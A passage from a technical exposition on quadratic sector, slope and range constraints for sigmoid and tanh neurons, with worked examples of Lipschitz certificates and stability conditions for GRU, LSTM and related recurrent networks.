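Both factors of 1/2 and the constant can move into the neighbouring weights and biases. Let a sigmoid layer compute y = σ(Wv + b) from its input v, and let the next layer form Vy + c. Write t for the output of the tanh neurons that replace the sigmoids. Then

t = tanh((W/2)v + b/2) and Vy + c = (V/2)t + (c + V**1**/2),

where **1** is the vector of ones. The incoming weights and biases are halved, the outgoing weights are halved, and each bias of the next layer grows by half the sum of the original outgoing weights in its row.

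As an example, take a network with two inputs, two sigmoid neurons and one output.

| Quantity | Sigmoid network | Equivalent tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into neuron 1 | 2, −4 | 1, −2 |
| Weights into neuron 2 | 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Biases of the two neurons | 1, −2 | 0.5, −1 |
| Weights into the output | 6, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Bias of the output | −1 | −1 + (6 − 2)/2 = 1 |

For the input (1, 0), the sigmoid neurons have pre-activations 3 and −1 and outputs 0.9526 and 0.2689. The network's output is 6 × 0.9526 − 2 × 0.2689 − 1 = 4.178. In the tanh version, the pre-activations are 1.5 and −0.5, the neurons' outputs are 0.9051 and −0.4621, and the network's output is 3 × 0.9051 + 0.4621 + 1, again 4.178. The two networks have the same output for every input, so any certificate for the tanh network is also a certificate for the sigmoid network.

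In a deeper chain, the conversion divides each weight matrix between two sigmoid layers by 4, a factor of 2 for each layer, and divides the first and last matrices by 2. A sigmoid network is thus a tanh network with much smaller weights. In convolutional layers with zero padding, a neuron at the border of the image receives fewer sigmoid outputs than one in the interior, so it needs a different added constant.

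Converting the network neither gains nor loses precision compared with the offset sector. Put s = x/2 for the new pre-activation and t = 2y − 1 for the new output. The tanh sector inequality then becomes

t(s − t) = 4 · (y − 1/2)(x/4 + 1/2 − y),

which is the offset sector inequality with a multiplier four times as large. The choice is one of convenience. The offset sector leaves the network alone, while the conversion lets us apply any theorem or program written for tanh without changing it.

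### Differences cancel the shift

A Lipschitz certificate compares two runs of the network. The sigmoid's value of 1/2 at the origin cancels in the difference between a neuron's two outputs, Δy = y − y′, and the biases cancel in the difference between its pre-activations, Δx. The certificate therefore requires only the slope constraint Δy(Δx/4 − Δy) ≥ 0, with no need to shift the sector or convert the network.

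The same holds for contraction, the property that any two trajectories of a system approach each other. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a recurrent network of sigmoid neurons always stays bounded, because its outputs do, but can still be chaotic, with nearby trajectories moving apart rapidly. Contraction therefore needs its own proof, which the tutorial gives using the slope constraint on differences. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* also works with differences throughout, so the sigmoid qualifies there as a function with slopes in [0, 1] even though its value at zero is not zero.

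In the loop xₖ₊₁ = σ(xₖ), the slope bound implies that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor of at least 4 at each step. Since one trajectory is constant at 0.659, all the others converge to 0.659, rather than to the wrong point derived from the false sector.

| Analysis | What it compares | What the sigmoid needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on outputs over a set of inputs | Actual values in one run | Offset sector, or conversion to tanh |
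| Lipschitz constant | Two runs | Slope bound only |
| Contraction of a recurrent network | Two trajectories | Slope bound only |
| Stability of one equilibrium | One trajectory and the equilibrium | Sector centred at each neuron's equilibrium values |

For the last row, *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* fixes one end of every chord at the neuron's steady-state input. The centre (0, 1/2) is suitable only if that input is zero.

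### Pair constraints for the sigmoid

The constraints that couple two neurons in the same run divide into those that need the shift and those that do not. The ordinary pair constraint uses the difference of two outputs, so it holds for the sigmoid as it stands, with 1/4 in place of 1:

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The constraint from oddness uses a sum, and there the two halves add up instead of cancelling. The sigmoid satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so its graph is symmetric about (0, 1/2), and it contains the point (−xⱼ, 1 − yⱼ) whenever it contains (xⱼ, yⱼ). Applying the slope bound to this point and (xᵢ, yᵢ) gives

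(yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)((xᵢ + xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)) ≥ 0.

For i = j, this is four times the offset sector inequality. For two different neurons, it adds information. Suppose the pre-activations are 1 and −1.1 and the proposed outputs are 0.74 and 0.48. These outputs satisfy the offset sectors, which allow 0.5 to 0.75 for the first neuron and 0.225 to 0.5 for the second. They also satisfy the ordinary pair constraint, since 0.26 × (0.525 − 0.26) is positive. But the pre-activations sum to −0.1, so the new constraint requires the outputs to sum to between 0.975 and 1. The proposed outputs sum to 1.22, so the new constraint rules them out.

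Applying the tanh oddness constraint to the sigmoid without the −1 would again produce false proofs. When both pre-activations are zero, the tanh version becomes 1 × (0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false.

The larger family yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0 of Vahedi Noori and colleagues needs the shift as well, so it applies to y − 1/2 but not to the sigmoid itself. Writing z for the vector of all shifted outputs yᵢ − 1/2, the constraint becomes

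zᵀQ(x/4 − z) ≥ 0.

The shifted sigmoid is odd, so Q may be any doubly dominant matrix. For each choice of Q, rewriting the constraint in terms of the original outputs adds linear and constant terms, as it did for a single neuron.

### A slope of 1 in the literature

The literature on certificates gives two values for the sigmoid's steepest slope, although it can be found with elementary calculus. The verification paper by Fazlyab and colleagues lists the sigmoid's slopes as lying in [0, 1]. The LipSDP paper by Fazlyab and colleagues likewise groups the sigmoid with ReLU and tanh under α = 0 and β = 1. Pauli and colleagues and Newton and Papachristodoulou use the upper bound 1/4.

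*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), a paper on fast Lipschitz bounds for deep networks, contains both values. Its general assumption lists the sigmoid with slopes in [0, 1], while its formula for a sigmoid on a limited interval has an upper bound of 0.25. If a comparison used slope 1 for the global bound and 0.25 for the local bound, part of the improvement would come from correcting the constant rather than from knowing the interval.

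These statements are all true, and certificates based on the wider interval are valid, because every chord with a slope between 0 and 1/4 also has a slope between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), however, defines the Lipschitz constant as the smallest valid factor and then states that it equals 1 for most activation functions, including the sigmoid. This is wrong for the sigmoid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects the value to 1/4, with a proof and a numerical search for the steepest point.

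The mistake is harmless to soundness only in this direction. Using the sigmoid's 1/4 for a tanh neuron would invalidate the certificate.

### What the wrong slope costs

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope bounds never make the certified Lipschitz bound worse. For a plain chain of sigmoid layers, we can calculate the improvement exactly.

Consider L sigmoid layers in a row, followed by a linear output. Let W₀ to W_L be the weight matrices, Δ₀ the change of the input between two runs, and Δₖ the change of layer k's outputs. Suppose the slopes lie in [0, β]. The diagonal version of LipSDP certifies the Lipschitz bound √ρ if there are diagonal matrices T₁ to T_L with nonnegative entries such that

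‖W_L Δ_L‖² − ρ‖Δ₀‖² + Σₖ 2 Δₖᵀ Tₖ(β Wₖ₋₁ Δₖ₋₁ − Δₖ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δ₀ to Δ_L. The sum runs over the layers k = 1 to L. Since the condition must hold for all vectors, we may rescale them. Put Δₖ = βᵏ δₖ. In the term for layer k, the factor β in front of the weight matrix combines with βᵏ⁻¹ to give βᵏ, and the whole term becomes

2β²ᵏ δₖᵀ Tₖ(Wₖ₋₁ δₖ₋₁ − δₖ).

The slope has disappeared from inside the brackets. The first term of the condition picks up the factor β²ᴸ, and the second stays as it was because Δ₀ = δ₀. Dividing everything by β²ᴸ gives

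‖W_L δ_L‖² − (ρ/β²ᴸ)‖δ₀‖² + Σₖ 2 β²ᵏ⁻²ᴸ δₖᵀ Tₖ(Wₖ₋₁ δₖ₋₁ − δₖ) ≤ 0.

This is the LipSDP condition for slopes in [0, 1], with multipliers β²ᵏ⁻²ᴸTₖ and with ρ/β²ᴸ in place of ρ. For β = 1/4, the multipliers of layer k grow by a factor of 16ᴸ⁻ᵏ and ρ grows by 16ᴸ. The step is reversible, so each solution for one slope bound gives a solution for the other, and the best ρ for slope 1 is exactly 16ᴸ times the best ρ for slope 1/4. The certified bound is the square root of ρ, so using slope 1 instead of 1/4 multiplies it by 4ᴸ, which is 4 for one layer, 16 for two and 64 for three.

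Converting the network to tanh gives the same factor. The conversion divides the first and last weight matrices by 2 and the L − 1 matrices between them by 4, for a total factor of 4ᴸ. Unlike the sigmoid, tanh has a maximum slope of 1. The cruder bound, which is the product of the norms of all weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of all activations, is also inflated by 4ᴸ.

Consider the chain σ(σ(σ(u))), with one neuron per layer and all weights equal to 1. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.0134. Using a maximum slope of 1 gives a certified bound of 1, which is about 75 times too large. Using 1/4 gives 1/64, or about 0.0156, which is about 17% too large. The remaining gap arises because the three neurons can't all be at their steepest point at once. The sigmoid has slope 1/4 only at an input of 0, and the second and third neurons receive inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

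A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same within a distance inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound. For three sigmoid layers, using slope 1 instead of the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4 would make that distance 64 times too small. Pauli and colleagues' training method enforces a chosen Lipschitz bound while the network learns, so using slope 1 there would restrict the weights far more than necessary.

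The factor 4ᴸ depends on the layers forming a chain. In a residual network, a layer's input is also added to its output, and this bypass has slope 1 whatever the activation is. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus that of the layer. For three blocks of the form v + σ(v), the bound is 1.25³ ≈ 1.95 with the correct slope of 1/4 and 2³ = 8 with the loose slope of 1, so the loose bound is about 4 times larger instead of 64. The loose slope doesn't increase bounds on output size by a fixed factor either. In the example with u between −1 and 1, the offset sector with slope 1 gives y ≤ 3/2, which is worse than the trivial bound y ≤ 1.

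An analysis that assumes slopes in [0, 1] can account for the sigmoid's smaller slope without changing its formulas. We replace the activation by φ(s) = σ(4s), which has a maximum slope of exactly 1, and divide the weights and biases that feed into it by 4, so the network's output stays the same. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* notes that common activations have slopes in [0, 1] "possibly after rescaling". The sigmoid satisfies this bound without rescaling, but the upper limit is tight only for the rescaled function.

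### Stability theorems that assume a zero at the origin

The question of whether activations must vanish at zero is older than neural-network verification. In the 1990s it came up for continuous-time recurrent networks of the form

dv/dt = −Dv + Wg(v) + I,

where D is a diagonal matrix of positive decay rates, W holds the connection weights, g applies the activation functions and I is a constant input. One stability theorem assumed g(0) = 0 and increasing activations whose slopes don't exceed the entries of a diagonal matrix G. It guaranteed a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory, provided that some positive diagonal matrix P makes the symmetric part of P(DG⁻¹ − W) positive definite. As stated, the theorem excluded the logistic sigmoid.

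The assumption is unnecessary, which can be shown with two shifts. The first replaces g(v) with g(v) − g(0), which vanishes at zero and has the same slopes, and adds Wg(0) to the constant input to compensate. For the sigmoid, this is the same step as absorbing the 1/2 into the next layer's bias. The theorem holds for every constant input, including the new one, so the network has exactly one equilibrium v\*.

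The second shift is used to prove that trajectories converge to the equilibrium. It replaces the state v with its deviation from the equilibrium, z = v − v\*. Each neuron's activation becomes g(z + v\*) − g(v\*), where z and v\* are the values for that neuron. This function also vanishes at z = 0 and has the same slope bounds, so the original stability proof applies to it.

Unlike the value at zero, the slope affects the theorem's condition. For the sigmoid, every entry of G is 1/4, so DG⁻¹ equals 4D. With a single neuron and decay rate 1, the equation is dv/dt = −v + wσ(v) + I, and the condition reduces to w < 4. This threshold is sharp in that, for every w > 4, some input I gives several equilibria. For w = 6 and I = −3, there are three, at 0 and at about ±2.58. A proof that uses slope 1 requires w < 1, so it does not cover 1 ≤ w < 4, where the network is also stable.

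## What global bounds miss about saturation, and what a bound on the output adds

The global constraints for tanh hold for many other functions, including the identity y = x and the zero function y = 0. Neither behaves like a saturating neuron, since the identity never levels off and the zero function's output never changes. Any proof that uses only these constraints must also hold for both functions, so checking whether a property fails for either one is a quick way to find out what the constraints can't prove.

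### The replacement test

The identity and the zero function are odd, pass through the origin and have a constant slope in [0, 1]. They therefore satisfy the sector bound, the slope bound and the constraints on pairs of neurons, including those from oddness. This also follows from the general form yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0, where the left side is 0 for every matrix Q because x − y = 0 for the identity and y = 0 for the zero function.

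Suppose that someone has proved a property of a tanh network from these constraints alone. Replace every tanh by the identity and keep the weights and biases. The constraints still hold, so each step of the proof is still valid, and the new network must have the property too. The same argument works for the zero function. Hence:

*If a claim becomes false when the identity or the zero function replaces tanh, the global [0, 1] sector, slope, pair and oddness constraints cannot prove it.*

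No choice of multipliers helps, and neither does a proof method stronger than the S-procedure. The test also takes little compute, because both replacements turn the network into a linear map plus constants, which we can analyse without a semidefinite program. For the sigmoid, the replacements are the line y = 1/2 + x/4 and the constant y = 1/2.

In *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) use the sector bound to derive a global stability condition for recurrent networks under linear feedback. They prove that the condition can have a solution only if the loop is stable both when the identity replaces the activations and when the zero function does. One quadratic function of the state must also decrease along the trajectories of both linear loops. They assume that the activations' outputs lie between −1 and 1,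 but the global condition does not use that limit.

The requirement of a common quadratic function matters, because a claim can pass the replacement test and still be false. Take the loop

x₁⁺ = 2φ(x₂), x₂⁺ = 2x₁ − 2φ(x₁),

where ⁺ marks the value at the next step. With φ equal to the identity, or with φ = 0, every starting state reaches zero in two steps. With φ = tanh, the state (0, 1) moves to (1.523, 0), then to (0, 1.228), and ends up alternating between points close to (1.915, 0) and (0, 1.915). The condition of La Bella and colleagues correctly rejects this loop. The identity takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), and the zero function takes (2, 0) to (0, 4). A quadratic function that decreased in both steps would have to be smaller at (0, 4) than at (0, 1), but it is 16 times larger.

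### Unlimited outputs and undiminished gain

The identity function also satisfies the global constraints, and its output is unbounded, so these constraints can't be used to prove a limit on a neuron's output that holds for all inputs. If the input of a single tanh neuron ranges from −100 to 100, the best upper bound they give is 100, although the output never reaches 1. A weighted sum of tanh neurons never exceeds the sum of the weights' absolute values, whatever the inputs are. The limit provable from the global constraints is at least the largest output of the same network with each tanh replaced by the identity. If the neurons have no biases, that output doubles when the input range doubles.

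The constraints also allow the identity, which has slope 1 everywhere, so they let a saturated neuron keep its full gain. Between x = 5 and x = 6, tanh rises by about 0.0000785, while the slope bound allows a rise of 1, almost 13,000 times as much. Since biases cancel in a Lipschitz certificate, the certified factor for tanh(u + 10) is also 1. For u between −1 and 1, the neuron actually multiplies changes in u by at most about 0.00000006.

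A Lipschitz certificate constrains each neuron's slope separately, so the constraints still hold if we replace some neurons by the identity and others by the zero function. In the earlier example tanh(3u) − tanh(2u), replacing the first tanh by the identity and the second by the zero function gives 3u, so no certificate based on these constraints can give a Lipschitz bound below 3.

The global bounds reflect saturation only in their lower end. Tanh levels off completely, so its lower bound has to be 0. The function 0.1x + 0.9 tanh(x) never levels off, and its slopes stay above 0.1, so its bounds can exclude the zero function. The sector for tanh therefore allows the ratio of output to input to fall towards zero, but it doesn't include the reason for this, which is that the output can't exceed 1.

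As a result, the sector is too loose in two places. At x = 20 it allows every output from 0 to 20, while tanh gives almost exactly 1. At x = 0.1 it allows an output of 0, while tanh gives 0.0997. Because tanh saturates at large inputs, the sector's lower line has to be y = 0 even near the origin, where tanh(x) is close to x. A controller that must act to stabilize an unstable plant therefore fails the replacement test, because the sector includes the zero function, which switches the controller off.

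### Range constraints

The missing fact is easy to write as a quadratic inequality. If the output always lies between l and h, then

(y − l)(h − y) ≥ 0.

This is a range constraint. For tanh it reads 1 − y² ≥ 0, and for the sigmoid y(1 − y) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues list it under the name "bounded nonlinearities" and warn that sector and slope bounds can be too conservative without it. In the vector (x, y, 1), the two constraints have the matrices

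```
tanh:                    sigmoid:
| 0    0    0 |          | 0    0     0  |
| 0   −1    0 |          | 0   −1    1/2 |
| 0    0    1 |          | 0   1/2    0  |
```

The row and column for x are zero because the constraint restricts the output without relating it to the input. Each neuron needs only one more multiplier, so range constraints add far fewer unknowns than pair constraints. The limits can't be tightened, since tanh gets arbitrarily close to ±1. Converting a sigmoid to tanh with t = 2y − 1 turns one range constraint into the other, up to a factor of 4, since 1 − t² = 4y(1 − y).

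The identity violates 1 − y² ≥ 0 when |x| > 1, so this bound rules it out as a counterexample. The clipped line, which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that interval, still satisfies the constraints because it is odd, its slopes lie in [0, 1] and its outputs lie in [−1, 1]. A claim that fails for the clipped line therefore cannot be proved even with range constraints. The zero function also satisfies the constraints, so the same limit applies to claims that fail for it.

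For positive x, the sector and the range constraint together allow outputs from 0 up to x or 1, whichever is smaller. At x = 20, adding the range constraint shrinks the allowed interval from [0, 20] to [0, 1]. At x = 0.5, it changes nothing because the sector already limits the output to at most 0.5.

### A loop that only the range constraint can bound

Consider a state that evolves by the rule

x⁺ = 0.9x + 2 tanh(x).

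A state with |x| ≤ 20 never leaves that interval, because |tanh(x)| ≤ 1 gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.9 · 20 + 2 = 20. Sector and slope bounds can't prove this, because the identity satisfies the same bounds as tanh, and replacing tanh with it gives x⁺ = 2.9x, which takes x = 20 to 58.

With the range constraint, the S-procedure finds a proof. Write y for tanh(x), so that x⁺ = 0.9x + 2y. The known facts are 400 − x² ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0, and the target is 400 − (x⁺)² ≥ 0. The multipliers 0.9 and 40 give

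400 − (0.9x + 2y)² = 0.9(400 − x²) + 40(1 − y²) + (0.3x − 6y)².

Comparing coefficients verifies the identity. On the right, the constants add up to 360 + 40 = 400, and the coefficients are −0.9 + 0.09 = −0.81 for x², −3.6 for xy, and −40 + 36 = −4 for y², which all match the left side. Every term on the right is nonnegative, which proves the claim. At x = 10, where y is almost exactly 1, the identity becomes 279 = 270 + 0 + 9.

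To find the multipliers, call them a and b. The remainder is

(400 − 400a − b) + (a − 0.81)x² − 3.6xy + (b − 4)y².

Its constant must not be negative, so b can be at most 400(1 − a). The quadratic part is nonnegative when a ≥ 0.81, b ≥ 4 and (a − 0.81)(b − 4) ≥ 1.8² = 3.24. With the largest allowed b, the last condition becomes −400(a − 0.9)² ≥ 0, so a = 0.9 and b = 40.

The multipliers cannot vary because the bound they prove is almost tight. The loop has an equilibrium at the positive solution of x = 20 tanh(x), which is less than 10⁻¹⁵ below 20. The equilibrium at zero is unstable, and a state that starts at 0.1 grows to 0.289, 0.823 and 2.095 and then climbs towards 20. No interval around zero that is noticeably smaller than [−20, 20] therefore keeps its states inside, so a single range constraint gives an essentially exact bound without the sector constraint.

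The sigmoid version is just as short. For x⁺ = 0.9x + 2σ(x), the claim is that states between 0 and 20 stay between 0 and 20. With y = σ(x),

x⁺(20 − x⁺) = 0.9 · x(20 − x) + 40 · y(1 − y) + (0.3x − 6y)².

The multipliers and the square are the same as before.

### Convergence and small changes

A range constraint can keep a state inside a set, but it can't help prove that the state settles at a point. The loop

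x⁺ = 3 + 2 tanh(x)

shows why. After one step every state lies between 1 and 5, and all trajectories converge to an equilibrium x\* just below 5, where the neuron's output y\* is about 0.9999. To prove convergence, one would show that the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks. Let v = x − x\* and w = y − y\*, so that the next distance is 2w. The slope bound gives w(v − w) ≥ 0. With multipliers λ and μ, the proof requires

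v² − 4w² − λ · w(v − w) − μ(1 − y²) ≥ 0

for all v and w. At the equilibrium itself, v and w are zero and y = y\*, so the left side equals −μ(1 − y\*²). The output is strictly below 1, which makes 1 − y\*² positive, about 0.00018. The left side is then negative unless μ = 0. It doesn't matter how close to saturation the neuron is, since any positive value has the same effect.

Without the range constraint the proof fails, because w = v makes the left side −3v². Adding the sector constraint around the origin doesn't help. In a proof of this form, only constraints that hold with equality at the equilibrium can have nonzero multipliers, and y(x − y) is about 4 there, so the sector's multiplier must also be zero.

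The range constraint is still useful here because it implies that the state lies between 1 and 5 after one step. On that interval the slope of tanh is at most 0.42, so the distance to the equilibrium falls by at least 16% with each further step. The proof therefore works with this local slope bound in place of the global one.

Lipschitz certificates have the same problem. Two tanh outputs can differ by at most 2, which gives 4 − Δy² ≥ 0. The left side equals 4 when the two runs coincide, so the multiplier must again be zero. The following function shows that no other argument can recover the missing information. Let φ be 0 from x = 0 to x = 5, rise with slope 1 until x = 6 and stay at 1 after that, with φ(−x) = −φ(x). The table compares this late-rising function with the others.

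| Function | Global sector, slope, pair and oddness constraints | Range constraint | Rise from x = 5 to x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | satisfied | satisfied | 0.0000785 |
| Identity | satisfied | violated | 1 |
| Zero function | satisfied | satisfied | 0 |
| Clipped line | satisfied | satisfied | 0 |
| Late-rising function | satisfied | satisfied | 1 |

The late-rising function satisfies every constraint in the table, yet it has full gain where tanh has almost none. Range constraints therefore rule out unbounded outputs but still allow saturated neurons to have full gain.

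### Gates as bounded multipliers

Recurrent networks with gates depend on bounded outputs more directly. A gate is a sigmoid neuron whose output g multiplies another signal v, so that the network passes on p = gv. Because g lies between 0 and 1,

p(v − p) = g(1 − g)v² ≥ 0.

This is the gate's range constraint multiplied by v², which is the sector bound [0, 1] for p in terms of v. The factor v² removes the constant term that makes ordinary range constraints useless for convergence. When the signal v is zero at the equilibrium, the inequality holds there with equality, so its multiplier can be positive.

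The range of the gate does not give a slope bound, however. If v = 1 in two runs and the gate is 0 in one and 1 in the other, the product differs by 1 even though v is the same. Bounds on the size of a gated network's state can use the range of the gates, but comparing two runs also requires knowing how fast the gates change with their inputs.

The products also prevent some existing theory from applying to gated networks. *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (Hilgert and Schwung, 2025) uses a stability theorem whose energy function integrates each activation over its own pre-activation. A gated signal depends on several pre-activations, so the corresponding integral generally depends on the path taken, and no such energy function exists. Hilgert and Schwung replaced the gate that controls the memory with trained constants, which removed the products. The modified network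 predicted about as accurately as standard gated networks on a data set of jet-engine failures.

### Stability conditions for GRU networks

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, keep the products and bound them with matrix norms. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates its state h from an input u by

h⁺ = g∘h + (1 − g)∘r, r = tanh(W u + U(f∘h) + b).

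The symbol ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate g and the forget gate f are each a sigmoid of their own weighted sum of u and h. Each new entry of the state is a weighted average of the old entry and a tanh output. If the old state lies in [−1, 1], so does the new one, for any weights and any inputs. States that start outside the interval shrink and enter it after finitely many steps. The proof that states stay in the interval uses no property of the sigmoid and tanh except their output ranges.

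A stronger property is input-to-state stability. It bounds the size of the state by a term that fades with time plus a term that grows with the largest input. The GRU conditions treat the bias b as a further input, so for a nonzero bias they guarantee a limit on the state rather than convergence to zero. Bonassi and colleagues assume inputs between −1 and 1 and write ‖·‖ for the largest sum of absolute values in a row of a matrix. Let s be this norm for the forget gate's weights and bias taken together. The gate's pre-activation is then at most s, and its output at most σ(s). Combined with the sector bound |tanh(x)| ≤ |x|, this gives the condition

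‖U‖ · σ(s) < 1.

If we knew only that the gate stays below 1, the condition would be ‖U‖ ≤ 1 at best. The sharper bound on the gate allows norms up to 1.135 for s = 2 and 1.007 for s = 5. Since σ(s) is at least 1/2, the condition never allows a norm of 2 or more, and it improves very little on ‖U‖ ≤ 1 once the weights are large enough to saturate the gate.

The same reasoning applies to the minimal gated unit, a smaller relative of the GRU with one gate and two thirds as many parameters. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) obtains a condition of the same form for it.

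Incremental input-to-state stability compares two trajectories. Their distance must stay below a fading term plus a term that grows with the difference between their inputs. The forget gate now enters through the change of a product,

Δ(f∘h) = Δf∘h + f∘Δh.

The range of f bounds the second term. In the first, h is at most 1 in size, but Δf requires the sigmoid's slope bound 1/4. The condition of Bonassi and colleagues for states that start in [−1, 1] contains both kinds of information:

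‖U‖(‖U_f‖/4 + σ(s)) < 1 − (1 + r̄)‖U_g‖ / (4(1 − σ(s_g))).

Here U_f and U_g are the weights from the state into the two gates, s_g is the counterpart of s for the update gate, and r̄ is an upper bound on the size of r. Newer architectures need the same split. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* bounds the change in a gated signal by the gate's size times the signal's change plus the gate's change times the signal's size, again using the slope 1/4.

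Bonassi and colleagues warn that their incremental condition may be very conservative. One reason is that it combines the update gate's steepest slope, which occurs where its output g is 1/2, with the smallest value of 1 − g, which occurs deep in saturation, although a gate can't have both at once. For s_g = 5, the gate can reach 0.9933, so the resulting factor 1/(4(1 − σ(s_g))) is about 37. The slope at output g is g(1 − g), so for small changes the true ratio of slope to 1 − g is g, which is less than 1.

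The researchers tested the condition on a simulated system of four water tanks. They trained two GRU networks, each with three layers of seven neurons, and penalised one of them during training for violating the condition. The penalised network satisfied it and reached an average fit of 97.05% on test data, compared with 97.21% for the other, but needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. In the unpenalised network, the left side of the condition exceeded the right by more than 3,000. That network still predicted slightly better, so the violation is little evidence that it was unstable. The small loss in accuracy may depend on the task, because simulations indicated that the tank system itself has the incremental property.

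### Bounded by design, but not incrementally stable

A pair of related architectures separates what the range provides from what the slope provides. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyse the chaos-free network, whose state follows

h⁺ = f∘tanh(h) + i∘tanh(W u + b)

with sigmoid gates f and i that depend on the input and the state. Each of the two products lies between −1 and 1, so states in [−2, 2] remain there. For bounded inputs, the network is input-to-state stable whatever its weights are. The forget gate stays below some number f̄ < 1, and |tanh(h)| ≤ |h|, so the contribution of the old state shrinks at every step.

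Incremental stability doesn't come for free. The sufficient condition is

f̄ + ‖R_f‖/4 + c̄‖R_i‖/4 < 1,

where R_f and R_i are the weights from the state into the gates and c̄ bounds the size of tanh(W u + b). In the experiments, the networks that the researchers trained without a stability penalty consistently violated it. They then removed the connections from a layer's state to its own gates, which sets R_f and R_i to zero. Only f̄ < 1 remains, and that always holds. The resulting decoupled-gate network is incrementally stable for all weights, because two trajectories with the same inputs now have the same gate values in the first layer, and the argument extends to each later layer in turn.

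### Cell states that accumulate

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores information in a cell state c, which it updates by adding new content to what it keeps:

c⁺ = f∘c + i∘tanh(W u + U h + b), h⁺ = o∘tanh(c⁺).

The gates f, i and o are sigmoids of the input u and the hidden state h. The cell state is a sum rather than an average, so it can grow well beyond 1. If the forget gate never exceeds f̄ and the added content never exceeds a, a cell state that starts within the limit a/(1 − f̄) stays within it. For f̄ = 0.9 and a = 2, the limit is 20, as in the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + 2 tanh(x).

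*LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) gives an early, restrictive condition for input-to-state stability. It requires (1 + ō)f̄ < 1, where ō and f̄ are the largest possible values of the output and forget gates, along with a second inequality for the added content. Since ō is at least 1/2, the forget gate must stay below 2/3, so less than 14% of a stored value survives five steps. A five-cell network trained under these constraints still fitted a simulated chemical reactor with 98% accuracy. Stability also gives an explicit bound on the outputs, but the researchers thought it might be too loose and instead estimated the output range from 2,964 random simulations. These support a statement that holds with high probability, but not a certificate.

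De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, replace the two inequalities with

f̄ + ī‖U‖ < 1,

where ī bounds the input gate. The forget gate may now come close to 1, at the price of smaller recurrent weights. With f̄ = 0.9, the norm of U has to be below 0.2, because ī is at least 1/2.

The bounds on the gates can be tightened iteratively. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, start from the fact that the hidden state never exceeds 1 in size. This limits the gates and the added content, which together limit the cell state. These limits give a hidden-state limit below 1, and they then repeat the calculation with this smaller value. Take an LSTM with one cell in which every gate and the added content have input weight 0.5, recurrent weight 1 and no bias, with inputs between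 −1 and 1. The limit on the cell state is 4.06 after the first round, 3.23 after the second and 3.11 after the third, and it converges to about 3.08.

Each round also relaxes the researchers' condition for incremental stability, and the first round gives the same condition as earlier published work. The states must start inside the smaller set, as they do with the usual starting value of zero. Yoshihara and colleagues then use the result to calculate an upper limit on how long an LSTM takes to return to normal outputs after a burst of faulty inputs.

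## Bounds that hold on an interval, and Lipschitz certificates

Proving that a saturated neuron has little gain requires knowing which part of the activation curve it uses. If the pre-activation stays between l and h, only the part of the curve over [l, h] matters, and that part fits into a narrower sector and has a smaller range of slopes than the whole curve. We therefore compute an interval for every pre-activation and replace the global sector and slope bounds with local ones.

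### Computing the intervals

The computation runs from the first layer to the last. Suppose that a neuron has weights wⱼ and bias b, and that its inputs lie in known intervals with midpoints cⱼ and half-widths rⱼ. Its pre-activation then lies in the interval

b + Σ wⱼcⱼ ± Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ.

Yin and colleagues obtain this formula by maximising and minimising the weighted sum over the box of inputs. Tanh and the sigmoid are increasing, so a pre-activation in [l, h] gives an output in [tanh(l), tanh(h)], or [σ(l), σ(h)] for the sigmoid. These output intervals are the input intervals of the next layer. This procedure, called interval propagation, takes little more computation than running the network twice.

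Take a tanh network with inputs u₁ and u₂ between −1 and 1, two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The last column gives the smallest and largest slope of tanh on each interval.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Interval | Output | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ + 0.5u₂ | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.905, 0.905] | [0.181, 1] |
| 2 | 0.5u₁ − 0.5u₂ + 3 | [2, 4] | [0.964, 0.999] | [0.0013, 0.0707] |
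| 3 | 2y₁ + 3y₂ | [1.08, 4.81] | [0.794, 0.9999] | [0.0003, 0.370] |

The third interval is slightly too wide, since the pre-activation ranges from 1.17 to 4.80. Neuron 1 has its smallest output at u = (−1, −1) and neuron 2 at u = (−1, 1), so no input produces both minima. Interval propagation ignores this because it stores a separate interval for each neuron and nothing about how the neurons depend on each other. The error is small here, but it builds up over many layers.

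The intervals are also quadratic constraints in their own right, as Fazlyab and colleagues note:

(x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0 and (y − tanh(l))(tanh(h) − y) ≥ 0.

For neuron 2, the second one confines the output to a band 0.035 wide. This helps bound the network's outputs, but it helps a Lipschitz certificate no more than the global range constraint does.

### Intervals that contain zero

On a symmetric interval [−r, r], the sector of tanh through the origin is

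[tanh(r)/r, 1].

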